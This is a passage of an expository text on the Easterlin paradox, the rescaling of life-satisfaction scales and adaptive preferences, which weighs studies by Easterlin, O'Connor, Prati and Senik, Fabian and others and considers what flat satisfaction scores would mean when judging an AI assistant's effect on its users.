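Oparina, Clark and Layard (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox at 50*, analysed ladder answers that Gallup collected from 1.5 million people in 158 countries between 2009 and 2019. The average was 4.5 in low-income countries, 5.2 and 5.7 in the two middle-income groups, and 6.7 in high-income countries. The 2.2-point gap between low- and high-income countries is about three times the fall in satisfaction among German men in their first year of unemployment, although the two figures come from different questions. On the whole, people in poor countries do not answer as if they were content with very little.

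Many people in low-income countries report high life satisfaction despite the gap in averages between rich and poor countries. Answers in low-income countries have a standard deviation of 2.27, so if they follow a bell curve, roughly one person in six gives an answer above the average for rich countries. An interviewer in a poor village will meet such people every day, and may remember them better than the larger number who answer 3 or 4.

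These countries differ in more than income. Oparina and colleagues first related each country's average ladder score to the logarithm of its gross domestic product (GDP) per person, which treats every doubling of income as an equal step. When they added social support, healthy life expectancy, freedom to make life choices, generosity and corruption, the coefficient on income fell from 0.62 to 0.35. This is a problem for anyone trying to find out what money does for people. It matters less for judging whether ladder scores reflect deprivation, because a short life and having nobody to turn to are also forms of deprivation.

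The comparison rules out the extreme view that poor people's standards fall until they are as satisfied as everyone else. But a large gap does not show that people's answers fully reflect their deprivation. Nobody knows how large the gap should be, and people in the poorest countries might place themselves lower still if they knew more about how others live. The size of the gap probably also depends on the question, since the ladder makes people think about wealth and power more than a plain satisfaction question does.

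### The Easterlin paradox and how economists test it

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin reported that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, but that Americans as a whole had not become steadily happier as their incomes rose. The second finding is unexpected if people in rich countries are more satisfied, because a country's satisfaction should then rise as it grows richer.

Economists have since extended the claim to many countries and restated it. The current version, in *The Easterlin Paradox* (Easterlin and O'Connor, 2020), is that richer people and richer countries are happier at any given time, but over the long run the growth rates of happiness and income "are not significantly related". Happiness here means answers to questions about life as a whole, including the ladder. Under this claim, satisfaction can rise in one country and fall in another, as long as the countries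 that grow faster do not gain more satisfaction. The claim covers only long-run trends. When the American economy shrank in 2007–09, happiness fell to its lowest recorded level, then recovered along with incomes.

Because happiness and income rise and fall together over the business cycle, a short run of data will almost always show them to be linked. Easterlin and O'Connor therefore work in two steps. For each country they draw a straight line through its average satisfaction in successive surveys, and the slope of that line is the country's trend. Then they compare the trends with growth rates across countries:

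h(i) = A + B·g(i) + e(i)

Here h is the average yearly change in satisfaction in country i, g is its average yearly growth in GDP per person, and e is the part of h the equation doesn't explain. B is the extra yearly rise in satisfaction that goes with one extra percentage point of growth. According to the paradox, B is zero or too small to matter.

They apply this to two sets of surveys. The World Values Survey and its European counterpart include a satisfaction question and cover 67 countries over an average of 27 years, though some countries have only three surveys. The Gallup World Poll uses the ladder and covers 123 countries over 12 to 15 years. The analysis leaves out most of the formerly communist countries of Eastern Europe, where incomes collapsed around 1990. In many of these countries the surveys began only after the collapse, so the data show a recovery and not a long-run trend.

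The table's middle column shows how many years one extra percentage point of annual growth would take to raise satisfaction by one point. The last column shows how much satisfaction rises when a country's income doubles. That conversion comes from *Does Economic Growth Meaningfully Improve Well-being?*, an analysis by Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their donations. The 0.7 comes from the same calculation.

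| Data and countries | Years to gain one point | Gain when income doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Values Surveys, 54 countries (preferred) | 1,000 | 0.07 |
| Gallup, 96 countries (preferred) | 500 | 0.17 |
| Values Surveys, all 67 countries | 200 | 0.4 |
| Gallup, all 123 countries | 170 | 0.4 |
| Gallup, formerly communist countries only | 100 | 0.7 |
| For comparison: richer against poorer countries at one time | 140 | 0.5 |

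O'Connor (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox*, a review of fifty years of debate, cites the figure of 100 years to show that growth does little for happiness even on the largest estimate. The figure is a poor illustration of that, because one extra percentage point of growth a year makes a country only about 2.7 times as rich after 100 years as it would otherwise have been. Gaining one point on the ladder from that increase is more than we would expect from the difference between rich and poor countries. Only the estimates of 500 and 1,000 years conflict with the comparison between countries, and the paradox rests on those estimates.

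Those two estimates are also imprecise. In the Gallup data, B is 0.002 with a standard error of 0.003, so the data are compatible with values up to about 0.008. That value corresponds to a gain of more than half a point when income doubles, which is as large as the gap between countries suggests. In the Values Surveys, the upper limit is about 0.35 points per doubling, which falls short of the gap. Some of the underlying trends are hard to believe. Based on three surveys, Pakistan's satisfaction appears to have risen by 0.175 points a year from 2001 to 2018, or about three points in all. Errors of this kind add noise, so a real relationship between growth and satisfaction can easily fail a test of significance.

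### The case against the paradox

In 2008 the economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers argued that the Easterlin paradox does not exist. They found that satisfaction rises with income by about the same amount whether one compares people within a country, different countries, or one country at different times. They also reexamined Japan, one of Easterlin's leading examples, where reported happiness stayed flat from 1958 to 1987 while the economy boomed. The wording of the Japanese survey question had changed during that period, and once they accounted for the changes, they found that satisfaction had risen with income. They accepted that Americans had not become happier, and treated the United States as an exception.

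Easterlin and O'Connor reply that the two critics, in a later paper with Daniel Sacks, confused short-term fluctuations with the long-term trend. That paper used only the first four rounds of the World Values Survey although a fifth was available, which left most countries with about ten years of data. It also split a European survey with up to thirty years of data into ten-year periods. Work by Stefano Bartolini and Francesco Sarracino, cited in O'Connor's review, gives the reply some independent support. They found that the link between growth and happiness weakens as the period lengthens and is no longer significant beyond about 15 years.

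The link also depends on Easterlin and O'Connor's own choices. When they accept countries with ten years of Gallup data instead of twelve, the relationship becomes positive and marginally significant, even without the formerly communist countries. They leave China out of the Gallup test because they count it as a country in transition from socialism. When Founders Pledge also left out India, on the ground that it made a similar gradual transition, the gain per doubling of income rose from 0.17 to 0.3 points. Adding data for 2020 had the same effect, though that was an unusual year because the pandemic cut incomes almost everywhere. Since leaving out one country can nearly double the estimate, it is weak evidence that growth does nothing or that it does a great deal.

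In *The Easterlin Paradox at 50*, Oparina and colleagues follow 106 countries year by year from 2009 to 2019, giving each country its own constant, much as the bereavement studies did for each person. In low-income countries, satisfaction rises with income, even after they control for health, social support and the other social variables. The results are mixed in middle-income countries, and they find no significant link in high-income countries. The first version of the paper, from 2024, described the paradox as the finding that growth does "not increase" wellbeing, which the 2026 version changed to "not necessarily increase".

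The weaker wording suits the evidence. With controls only for country and year, the coefficient for high-income countries is 1.21, larger than the 0.89 for low-income ones. It is not statistically significant because the estimate is so uncertain, with a plausible range from about −0.3 to 2.8. The study therefore gives good evidence that growth helps in poor countries, but little evidence either way about rich ones. In Economics Observatory's *Does getting richer make people happier?*, a summary for general readers, the same researchers say that eleven years is a short period for studying long-run trends, and that it is hard to tell whether higher incomes produce better health and social support or the other way round.

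O'Connor rejects even the result for poor countries, because yearly data mostly capture the business cycle. In his and Easterlin's long-run data, the link between growth and satisfaction is weaker in the 71 less-developed countries than in the developed ones, and it is not significant in either group. His most striking case is Nigeria, where income per person more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012 while average satisfaction fell. In India, according to the data in Easterlin and O'Connor's appendix, the ladder score fell by 0.109 points a year from 2006 to 2018, about 1.3 points in all, while income per person more than doubled.

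If Indians had simply got used to higher incomes, their scores would have stayed level. The 1.3-point drop means that something else made their lives worse, their hopes rose well ahead of their incomes, or a change in the survey affected their answers. Data from a single country cannot show which explanation is right, and O'Connor warns against drawing conclusions from one country at a time.

Satisfaction scales have a maximum, so countries that start high have less room to rise. *Explaining Happiness Trends in Europe by Welfare Policies and Economic Growth* (Welsch, 2024) covers ten European countries between 1981 and 2018. Easterlin and O'Connor had found that satisfaction rose most where welfare benefits became more generous, and that growth made no significant difference. But satisfaction rose most in Spain, Italy and France, which started low, and fell in Denmark and Sweden, which started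 high. The starting level alone accounts for 90 percent of the differences in trend. Once Welsch controls for it, growth also predicts rising satisfaction. The estimated effect of growth hardly changes, from 0.294 to 0.304, but it becomes precise enough to be marginally significant.

Welsch suggests that countries near the top have little room to rise. Chance would produce some of the same pattern, because a country whose score happened to be too low in 1981 would tend to go up afterwards whatever its economy did. These explanations are difficult to separate with only ten countries, so the finding is best treated as a warning that failure to find a link between growth and satisfaction may reflect noisy data.

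Averages can also hide changes in how satisfaction is distributed. *Economic Growth Evens-Out Happiness* (Clark, Flèche and Senik, 2014) found that growth had reduced both the share of people who are very unhappy and the share who are perfectly happy. The average may barely move when both groups shrink. Someone who cares most about people in misery would still consider this progress, but would miss it if they looked only at a country's mean score.

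### Why growth might leave satisfaction flat

Economists offer three main explanations for the paradox: people's aspirations rise, they compare themselves with others who are also getting richer, and growth has harmful effects that cancel its benefits.

The effect of rising aspirations follows from the equations of Frederick and Loewenstein, in which feeling depends on the gap between a person's circumstances and the level they are used to. Suppose income rises by one unit every year and the level people are used to moves halfway toward current income each year. That level never catches up with income, and the gap settles at two units. If income rises by two units a year, the gap settles at four. On this account, people in a fast-growing country are more satisfied than they would be without growth, but their satisfaction does not keep rising, and it drops when growth stops. A test that compares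 trends in satisfaction with growth rates would therefore find no relationship, even though growth was doing people some good.

Comparison with others has the most direct evidence. Clark, Frijters and Shields, in *Relative Income, Happiness, and Utility*, argue that satisfaction may depend on relative as well as absolute income, which in a simple version looks like this:

H = a·ln(y) + b·ln(y / ȳ)

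In this equation, y is a person's income and ȳ is the average income of the people she compares herself with. If Amina's pay doubles and nobody else's does, both terms rise. If every teacher's pay doubles, the second term stays the same and only the term with a rises. If a were zero, richer people would always be happier than poorer ones, but growth for everyone would make nobody happier. Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2009), in *Does Relative Income Matter?*, report that in American surveys since 1972, people with the same income are less happy when the people they compare themselves with earn more.

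Comparison cannot explain the gap between countries, however, at least if people compare themselves mainly with their neighbours. The equation implies that a doubling of income should matter less between countries, where only a applies, than between people in one country, where both a and b do. Oparina and colleagues instead find that a doubling of income is associated with a difference of about 0.5 points on the ladder between countries and about 0.3 between people within a country. Founders Pledge similarly objects that if people judged themselves only against those around them, people in poor countries would not be much less happy than people in rich ones.

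Easterlin, in O'Connor's account, attributes the gap in satisfaction between rich and poor countries to social policy. The countries that industrialised first were also the first to introduce social insurance, protection for workers and public health measures, and on this view those policies, rather than wealth, raised satisfaction. Easterlin and O'Connor point out that Germany introduced social insurance in the 1880s, when its income per person was below $4,000 in 2011 dollars, and that Costa Rica began its social policies in the 1940s at about $3,000. The claim is plausible and fits the finding that the effect of income on satisfaction across countries shrinks when researchers allow for health and social support, but it is hard to test because few countries have been rich for long without such policies.

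The third explanation is that growth itself is responsible, because it can bring congestion and pollution, weaken trust and friendship, and destroy secure jobs. In China, satisfaction fell during the 1990s despite fast-rising incomes, because state firms laid off workers and the social safety net broke down. Satisfaction recovered once the government began to address unemployment and rebuild the safety net. O'Connor also describes a theory of "defensive growth", in which people who have lost common goods, such as safe streets or companionship, work and spend more to replace them privately. This raises GDP but further erodes the common goods. He cites evidence that satisfaction tends to rise with growth in countries where inequality is stable or falling and social trust does not decline. Clark and Senik (2010), in *Will GDP Growth Increase Happiness in Developing Countries?*, also look to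 the nature of growth for part of the explanation.

### Gains, losses and the meaning of a flat line

The three explanations have very different consequences for life satisfaction as a standard. If growth brings costs that cancel its benefits, flat satisfaction scores are accurate because people's lives did not get better overall. If people's standards rise with their incomes, national averages look the same, but people's lives may have improved in ways that are not reflected in the scores.

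A defender of satisfaction measures can therefore accept the paradox. Plant (2022) does this in *Will faster economic growth make us happier?*, a philosopher's reply to writers who want faster growth. He takes the satisfaction data at face value and concludes that governments should look beyond growth for ways to improve people's lives. On this reading, GDP is the faulty measure. The variation between countries supports him, because it shows that people's standards do not cancel every improvement. Satisfaction has risen over long periods in most of the countries that Easterlin and O'Connor studied, and in Europe it rose most where welfare benefits became more generous. The predicted change in satisfaction differed by 0.85 points between the country that cut benefits most and the one that raised them most.

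Taking satisfaction scores at face value is least convincing in cases like India's. Between 2006 and 2018, Indians' incomes doubled and their life expectancy rose by several years, but their satisfaction score fell by 1.3 points. If their lives really got worse, something must have outweighed both gains. That is possible, but the satisfaction score alone can't identify the cause. It is at least as plausible that Indians judged better lives by higher standards. People in growing countries may also feel better than they used to but have changed what they mean by the numbers, in which case the paradox would come partly from how they use the scale.

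The Easterlin paradox concerns income gains and does not imply that people get used to losses. Easterlin and O'Connor cite research by Jan-Emmanuel De Neve and others showing that satisfaction falls more in a recession than it rises in an equally large expansion. They attribute this to debt. In good years people judge their income against other people's, but when incomes fall they judge it against what they earned when they took out their mortgage, so it helps little that their neighbours are in the same position. After the collapse of communism, satisfaction returned to its earlier level only after GDP had grown by about 25 percent.

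Because of this asymmetry, life satisfaction is better at detecting economic harm than economic progress. An AI system that cost many people their incomes within a year or two would probably lower their reported satisfaction, and the German studies of poverty and unemployment suggest that it would stay lower while they remained poor or out of work. An AI system that made everyone twice as rich might raise it very little. A third case is a slow loss that people hardly notice, in which they judge each year against a slightly worse one before it. Recessions are too sudden to show how reported satisfaction would change in that case, and nobody has done the long-term comparison of declining countries that would show it.

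## Changed feelings or changed use of the scale

When a country's average satisfaction score stays near 7 for decades, its people may feel about as satisfied as before, or they may feel better or worse but now mean something different by 7. The studies of bereavement, unemployment and growth rely on reported scores, so many of their findings fit either explanation.

### From a feeling to a number

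To answer a satisfaction question, a person judges how satisfied she is and then picks a number for that judgement. Researchers call the judgement latent satisfaction, because nobody else can observe it, and the rule that turns it into a number the reporting function. Fabian (2021), in *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data*, compares respondents to teachers. Two teachers may agree about the quality of an essay, but the stricter one will still give it a lower mark.

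Fabian builds on a model by Marc Fleurbaey and Didier Blanchet, in which a respondent must decide which parts of her life to consider, how much weight to give each, and which possible lives the scale covers. Amina may answer 8 if her scale covers the lives of teachers she knows, but 5 if it covers the lives she hoped for at 25. A respondent who makes these decisions differently in two surveys can give different answers even if her satisfaction hasn't changed. Fabian calls this scale norming, and economists usually call it rescaling.

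Rescaling can happen slowly, without anyone noticing. When Peter Ubel and colleagues asked people to compare their health with "perfect health", those given no further guidance pictured health somewhere between that of a 20-year-old and that of a healthy person their own age, so their standard must drop as they get older. The standard can also rise. A woman who answers 8 and whose life keeps improving may go on answering 8 to leave room for further improvements she foresees. Fabian suggests that this might be why average satisfaction in rich countries seldom rises above 8.

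It is often hard to tell whether a person's life has changed or their use of words has. Fabian retells the case of a man in the early stages of chemotherapy. When researchers asked whether his condition limited his hobbies, he said "quite a bit", because gardening had become very difficult. Four weeks later he could not garden at all and had started to read, and he said "a little". He may have found that he liked reading almost as much, in which case his second answer was good news. He may also have stopped counting gardening among his hobbies because he could no longer do it.

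### Treadmill and rescaling

Prati and Senik write the two explanations of a flat score as a pair of equations:

Hedonic treadmill: LS = f(h(c, a))

Rescaling: LS = f(h(c), a)

LS is the score a person reports, c is their circumstances, such as income or health, and a is their aspiration level. The function h gives their latent satisfaction, and f is the reporting function. The equations differ only in where a appears. On the hedonic treadmill, a is an input to h, so people with higher aspirations are less satisfied with the same circumstances. Under rescaling, a is an input to f, so higher aspirations don't change how satisfied people feel but lead them to report a lower score for the same feeling.

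Suppose a family's circumstances improve from 5 to 7, and their aspirations rise from 0 to 2. If latent satisfaction equals circumstances minus aspirations, and people report it accurately, the family feels 5 in both years and answers 5. If latent satisfaction equals circumstances, and people subtract their aspirations when they choose a number, the family feels 5 in the first year and 7 in the second, but answers 5 both times. A longer series or a bigger sample would not distinguish the two explanations, because they predict the same score every year.

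The two processes can also occur together. Fabian describes people who practise gratitude for their health during a lockdown. They lower the standard by which they judge their lives and feel better as a result. He calls this a reference point shift, because the change in the scale causes a change in the feeling. Prati and Senik likewise see little reason to think that only one process occurs.

A visa lottery gave researchers a rare chance to check people's answers against facts. New Zealand admits some Tongans by lottery, and Steven Stillman and colleagues surveyed winners and losers two to five years afterwards. The winners had moved and earned more, yet on a ten-step ladder from the poorest to the rich they placed themselves no higher than the losers did. When asked where they had stood in Tonga, the winners chose a step that was on average 0.75 lower than their present one. Their incomes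 had risen, so they were right to remember an improvement, and their current ladder scores alone would have been misleading. Researchers have no measure like income against which to check reports of satisfaction.

### A scale that shifts or stretches

Prati and Senik assume that people take 0 as the worst life possible at the time of the survey and 10 as the best. When their idea of either changes, so does the meaning of every number in between:

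LS(t) = (h(t) − k(t)) / d(t)

Here h(t) is latent satisfaction in year t, k(t) is the latent satisfaction of the worst possible life, and d(t) is the size of one step. The first survey sets the units, so in that year k is 0 and d is 1. If the best possible life improves and the worst stays the same, the scale stretches. After a 10 percent stretch, a person whose latent satisfaction remains 8 reports 8 divided by 1.1, or about 7.3. If the best and worst possible lives improve by the same amount, the scale shifts. After an upward shift of 2, the same person reports 6, though her latent satisfaction is still 8.

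To find out how far the scale has moved, Prati and Senik use surveys that also ask people how satisfied they were some years ago. They assume that people remember the old feeling reasonably well and place it on today's scale. Suppose a man answered 7 in 2020. In 2025 he answers 7 again, but says that five years ago he was at 6. He gave the same feeling a 7 at the time and a 6 now, so the scale must have moved. If it only shifted, it went up by one step, and his present 7 is worth 8 on the 2020 scale. If it only stretched, each step has grown by a factor of 7/6, and his present 7 is worth about 8.2. One remembered score is not enough to estimate both a shift and a stretch, so Prati and Senik calculate every series twice, once assuming only a shift and once assuming only a stretch.

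The table gives their corrected averages. The American and Ukrainian surveys used the Cantril ladder, and the German and French ones a satisfaction question.

| Country and years | Reported score | Corrected for a shift | Corrected for a stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1959–63 to 2004–08 | 6.59 to 7.11 | 6.59 to 12.68 | 6.59 to 17.21 |
| Germany, 2019 to 2020 | 7.61 to 7.69 | 7.30 to 6.71 | 7.30 to 6.71 |
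| France, 2019 to 2020 | 6.60 to 6.72 | 6.72 to 6.61 | 6.72 to 6.61 |
| Ukraine, 2018 to 2023 | 4.66 to 4.67 | 4.66 to 2.66 | 4.66 to 3.26 |

The American series combines nineteen surveys, starting with Cantril's original one. The reported score rises slightly, but the rise coincides with changes of survey programme, and there is no clear trend within each programme. In every survey, people rated their present life above their life five years earlier, by 0.74 points on average. Prati and Senik use these remembered gains to correct the scores for changes in how people use the scale. If the scale shifted, latent satisfaction roughly doubles over the half-century. If it stretched, latent satisfaction grows about 2.6 times, nearly as fast as income per person, and the Easterlin paradox disappears. The corrected values exceed 10 because they are in steps of the 1959 scale.

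They do not conclude that Americans became more than twice as happy. The correction assumes only rescaling and no adaptation, the uncorrected series assumes the reverse, and they consider both assumptions implausibly extreme. If both occurred, latent satisfaction rose, but by less than the corrected series suggests.

In a crisis the correction works in the other direction. In three quarters of the countries surveyed, reported satisfaction in 2020 was at least as high as in the previous three years, although anxiety and depression increased by about a quarter worldwide. Germans looking back in 2022 rated 2020 well below the years before it. In Ukraine, the average ladder score in 2023, during the Russian invasion, was almost exactly the same as in 2018. But Ukrainians surveyed in 2023 rated their lives five years earlier at 6.56, nearly two points above the score recorded in 2018. Prati and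 Senik interpret this to mean that the war lowered both people's satisfaction and their idea of the best possible life, so the score stayed the same.

The two Ukrainian surveys interviewed different people, and millions fled the country between them, so some of the gap may reflect who remained to be surveyed. Ukrainians may also remember the years before the invasion as better than they seemed at the time. Even so, it is hard to believe that scores would stay stable in a country under attack if people still used the scale the same way, and a memory error would have to be very large to explain a two-point gap.

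### How far to trust remembered satisfaction

The correction depends on people's memory of their past satisfaction. Prati and Senik allow for errors in recall, but they assume that the average error is the same whether people look back two weeks or five years. To estimate it, they asked about 1,600 Americans in January 2024 to place themselves on the ladder, and two weeks later to recall where they had stood. People's use of the scale can hardly have changed in two weeks, so they treat the difference between the two answers as entirely memory error. On average, people remembered their satisfaction as 0.12 points lower than they had reported it.

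To check that the average error does not grow with time, they used income, which people report in pounds, so rescaling cannot affect the answers. They asked 557 British people for their income one and two years earlier and compared the answers with what the same people had said at the time. The average error was about the same for both years. This supports the assumption only indirectly, since people can work out what they used to earn but have no record of how satisfied they were. The check also covers only two years, while the American surveys ask people to look back five.

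Based on the figures in Prati and Senik's appendix, an average error of about 0.74 points over each five-year interval, six times their two-week estimate, would account for the entire upward shift of the American scale. When they tried errors of up to 0.6 points, latent satisfaction still rose, though necessarily by much less.

An error of 0.74 points is quite possible when people expect to have improved. Fabian describes an experiment by the psychologist Michael Ross, who put students through a study-skills course that did not improve their skills. Students who rated themselves 6 out of 10 both before and after the course recalled having started at 4. They assumed the course had worked and adjusted their memories to fit. People who believe that life generally gets better might do the same with their satisfaction. Memory errors also differ between countries. In data collected by Farid Anvari,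 the two-week error was more than three times as large in South Africa as in Western countries. Prati and Senik advise against using their estimate outside the West.

Hindsight may have affected the results for the pandemic as well. All the German recollections date from 2022, and the corrected German series is what people remembered that year, plus 0.12. The French survey asked about the previous year throughout the pandemic, and its results are weaker. In 2020, French people gave their present life and their life a year earlier the same average score, 6.72, so the fall of 0.1 in the table comes entirely from the allowance for memory error. They did not rate 2020 much lower until 2021, when they gave it 5.96. That drop puts the French well above their pre-pandemic satisfaction in the corrected series for 2021, which is hard to believe. It seems more likely that people came to think worse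 of 2020 once it was over.

Another objection, from Easterlin, is that when people try to recall their past satisfaction, they actually recall their past circumstances and judge them by today's aspirations. A woman who earns twice what she did in 1990 would then say she was less satisfied in 1990, even if she was just as satisfied then as she is now. If Easterlin is right, remembered scores fit the treadmill as well as they fit rescaling, and the correction measures how much people's aspirations have risen.

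The corrected scores do better than the reported ones on some tests. In a British sample of 990 people, year-on-year changes in reported satisfaction correlated at 0.34 with people's statements of whether they were more satisfied than a year before. For corrected changes, the correlation was 0.53 or 0.60, depending on the version. These higher correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the corrected change and the direct statement both contain the person's present view of last year. Prati and Senik also used the German panel from the 1980s, in which events such as marriage, childbirth and job loss explained 1.5 to 2.2 percent of the changes in corrected satisfaction and 1.1 percent of the changes in reported satisfaction.

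The stretch version of the German results makes the birth of a child a clear gain, which might solve the puzzle of why reported satisfaction falls after a birth. But it also reduces the effect of losing a partner in the past year from −0.60 points to −0.04, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the shift version, the effect is −0.80. It is implausible that people barely mind being widowed, so the stretch correction must be wrong somewhere, at least for individuals. Prati and Senik leave it to later research to establish which version is psychologically sound.

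Caspar Kaiser had already used a simpler question from a British panel, which asks whether people are more satisfied than a year ago, less satisfied or about the same. The answers show which way the scale has moved but not how far. *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox* (Harrison, 2025) reports that most of Kaiser's estimates of what affects satisfaction stayed about the same size after he corrected for rescaling. This fits the fact that a change of scale shared by everyone cancels out when researchers compare people in the same year, though not when they measure a national trend.

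### Graphs, interviews and life events

Fabian tested for scale norming by asking 278 master's students and a representative sample of 1,050 Australians to draw a line graph of their life satisfaction over the past ten years. They also rated their current satisfaction from 1 to 10 and said what rating they would have given ten years ago. Because the graph and the ratings depend on the same memories, bad memory alone is a poor explanation when someone draws a steep climb but gives the same number for both dates.

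Fabian found 82 people (6.2 percent) whose graph moved a long way while their numbers barely changed, and another 98 whose graph and numbers moved in opposite directions. Together they make up 13.6 percent of the sample. He concedes that this does not prove scale norming, since some people may have answered carelessly, and others may use steps so wide that even a large change doesn't move them to the next number. Only 1.5 percent meet his strictest definition, which also leaves out the people whose graph and numbers moved in opposite directions. Of the 1,127 people whose graphs showed noticeable movement, only 147 (13 percent) ended up close to where they began. If the graphs are right, yearly scores may make adaptation look more common than it is.

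People also say that their scales change. When Prati and Senik asked Americans how their idea of the best possible life compared with five years before, 42 percent said it was higher, 20 percent lower and 38 percent about the same. Half thought the worst possible life had stayed the same. Around 30 percent reported no change at either end of the scale, and older people were less likely to report a change.

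Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues (2024) interviewed about 100 British residents for 30 to 60 minutes each about how they arrived at their answers to questions about life satisfaction. *Evidence Against the Simple Validity of Life Satisfaction Scales*, an early conference draft, reports some support for the scales, in line with earlier validation studies. But many people never used the top of the scale, and major shocks seemed to change what its numbers meant to them. Older people more often took the question to be about how their life had gone than about how it was going. Such interviews show how respondents think they use the scale, but not how much this affects a national average.

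Harrison tried to detect rescaling without relying on people's memories. If each step on the scale now stands for a larger change in feeling than it did thirty years ago, losing a job will lower people's answers by fewer steps, even if it hurts just as much. Harrison tracked the effects of five events in about 650,000 yearly answers to the German panel from 1991 to 2022: becoming unemployed, losing a partner to death, separating, starting a relationship and moving in together.

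The effect of unemployment fell from about 0.6 points to 0.3. The effect of moving in with a partner also shrank, and there were weaker signs of the same for new relationships. The effects of separation and of a partner's death did not clearly change. Averaged across the five events, with more weight on the more precise estimates, the effect shrank by about 35 percent. If the true effects stayed constant, each step on the scale would now be about one and a half times as large as in the early 1990s, and an average German answer of 7 would be equal to about 11 on the old scale. The scale would have stretched by roughly 8 percent every five years, close to the 10 percent implied by Prati and Senik's stretched American series.

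The agreement should not count for too much. A stretched scale ought to shrink every effect, but the estimate for a partner's death rose by 17 percent, with a margin of error running from a fall of about half to a rise of about 70 percent. Unemployment may also really have become less painful as German jobs became easier to find, though the decline remained when Harrison allowed for how common unemployment was in each person's region and age group. When Harrison left out people who had already been through an event, the average decline was only about 20 percent.

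Allowing for income did not change the result either. Harrison acknowledges that this is awkward for the theory, because rising living standards are the usual explanation of why people's scales would stretch. The method also cannot detect a shift of the whole scale, because a shift leaves the differences between scores unchanged. If the scale shifted down by about 4 points while it stretched, Germans are no more satisfied than they were.

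Other evidence points against large rescaling. Daniel Kahneman and Alan Krueger reasoned that rescaling should affect how people judge their whole life but not how they report feeling during the day. They found, as Harrison notes, that circumstances had similar effects on both and that there was "scant evidence" of rescaling. Fabian cites a meta-analysis of 19 studies of patients, in which changes of scale between two assessments were common but mostly small, and went in both directions. Small changes may still add up over fifty years if they keep going the same way, but nobody has followed patients for that long.

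### Differences between people and between steps

Rescaling concerns one person or one country over time. People may also use the scale differently from each other at a single moment, and researchers have two main tools for measuring this. The older is the vignette, a short description of an invented person whose satisfaction every respondent rates. If Danes rate the invented person higher than Italians do, researchers infer that Danes mark more generously and adjust the Danes' scores. Fabian cites a study of ten European countries in which Denmark had the highest raw satisfaction but dropped to fifth after this adjustment. In another study, the adjustment removed a difference between Americans and the Dutch in satisfaction with income.

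Daniel Benjamin and colleagues developed the newer tool, the calibration question, in which people rate something measurable, such as the brightness of a light or the colour of a shape. Someone who rates every light as dim may also rate their life strictly. Both tools depend on assumptions that are hard to test. Vignettes work only if people read the descriptions alike and judge the invented person by the standards they apply to themselves. Calibration questions work only if people who are strict about lights are also strict about satisfaction. Few long-running surveys have included either tool, so neither can settle what happened to satisfaction over the past fifty years.

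Even if nobody's use of the scale changed, its steps could be uneven, so that going from 3 to 4 meant a larger gain than going from 7 to 8. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, tested this on 1,268 British adults in four ways. They told half of them to treat the steps as equal and compared their answers with those of the rest, they compared people's ratings of their own height and of their own weight with the true figures, and they had people set the width of each step with sliders. On a measure that runs from 0 for even steps to 1 for a scale with a single jump, the results lay between 0.105 and 0.151. This means the steps are somewhat uneven, but the four methods gave different results for which ones are wider. When Kaiser and Lepinteur reanalysed published economics papers on wellbeing, unevenness of this size was enough to reverse the direction of about 20 percent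 of the results. It affected comparisons of effect sizes more, and could change the estimated income needed to make up for unemployment about tenfold. Such comparisons are a shaky basis for deciding how much harm an AI system may cause in return for a benefit.

### What a flat score can hide

Suppose the regular users of an AI assistant give an average answer of 7 this year and again in five years. Their lives may still have got worse. They may see less of their friends and feel lonelier, but so does everyone they know, and they have come to expect less of a good life. In that case their score hides a decline, as scores seem to have done in Ukraine, and the developer needs to find out what the assistant contributed to the decline and change that.

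An unchanged score could also hide an improvement. People may feel better because the assistant has spared them years of paperwork and helped them catch illnesses early, but they now take these benefits for granted and rate their lives more strictly. A developer who read the unchanged score as failure might withdraw an assistant that was helping people.

A third possibility is that the score is right and people feel as satisfied as they did before. This could be true of users whose lives have hardly changed, and also of people like the man who gave up the cello and no longer minds. Better measurement would not show anything wrong with his answer, and it would not settle whether his contentment is enough for a good life, which is a question about wellbeing.

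The developer could ask users how satisfied they were five years ago. People in the first group would tend to remember a higher score than they gave at the time, and people in the second a lower one. But contented people can give these answers too, if Easterlin is right that they judge their old circumstances by their present standards. In the 1978 study of accident victims, paralysed people rated their lives before the accident higher than the controls rated theirs. They may have remembered those lives accurately, or the lives may have seemed better in contrast with what came after.

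Comparing users with non-users in the same year would remove any change of scale that the two groups share, but not one that the assistant caused in its users. Prati and Senik could judge whether their correction made sense for Ukraine because everyone knew about the war. If an assistant changes people's expectations a little each year, the developer will have no single event to prompt them to recheck a steady rating of 7.

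## Contentment and wellbeing: two arguments from adaptation

Even if a 7 on the satisfaction scale meant the same to everyone in every year, some people who had always lived with very little would probably still answer 7. Amartya Sen, the economist who drew attention to the Bengal widows, has argued since the 1980s that such answers are poor evidence of how well someone's life is going. Other writers have taken his examples to show either that contented people can be badly off, or that badly-off people are less content than they say. A designer who wants to judge AI by satisfaction needs to distinguish these claims, because a better survey could help only if people are less content than they say.

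### Learning to want little

In an address published in the New York Review of Books, Sen describes how people respond to inequality when they see no way out of it. They learn not to long for what looks impossible and take whatever pleasure they can from "small mercies". Anyone who measures these people's wellbeing by pleasure or fulfilled desires will therefore underestimate how deprived they are.

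Sen's examples come from India, where defenders of existing arrangements pointed out that rural women did not envy men or long for reform. He accepts that this was largely true, and that illiterate Indians may not have been acutely unhappy about being unable to read. Only 41 percent of adults, and 28 percent of women, were literate at the time. But the women were still less free than men, and people who could not read could not do anything that requires reading. Sen judges a society by such freedoms, which he elsewhere calls capabilities, meaning real opportunities to do or be what a person has reason to value. He adds that nothing in history suggests women will fail to value more freedom once they have experienced it.

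In 1983 the political theorist Jon Elster described a related process, named after the fox in the fable who cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour. In LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns explains that the process begins when a person wants something she cannot have. This is painful, and she escapes the pain by unconsciously ceasing to want it. Elster's definition covers only how the preference changes, so it does not depend on whether she ends up worse off.

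Martha Nussbaum's version does depend on that. She lists capabilities that every human life needs, and she calls a preference adaptive when injustice, oppression, ignorance or unthinking habit leads people not to want something on the list. The philosopher Serene Khader gives a more exact definition with three conditions. The preference must be inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, she must have formed it in conditions that were bad for her flourishing, and we must think that she would not have formed it in better ones.

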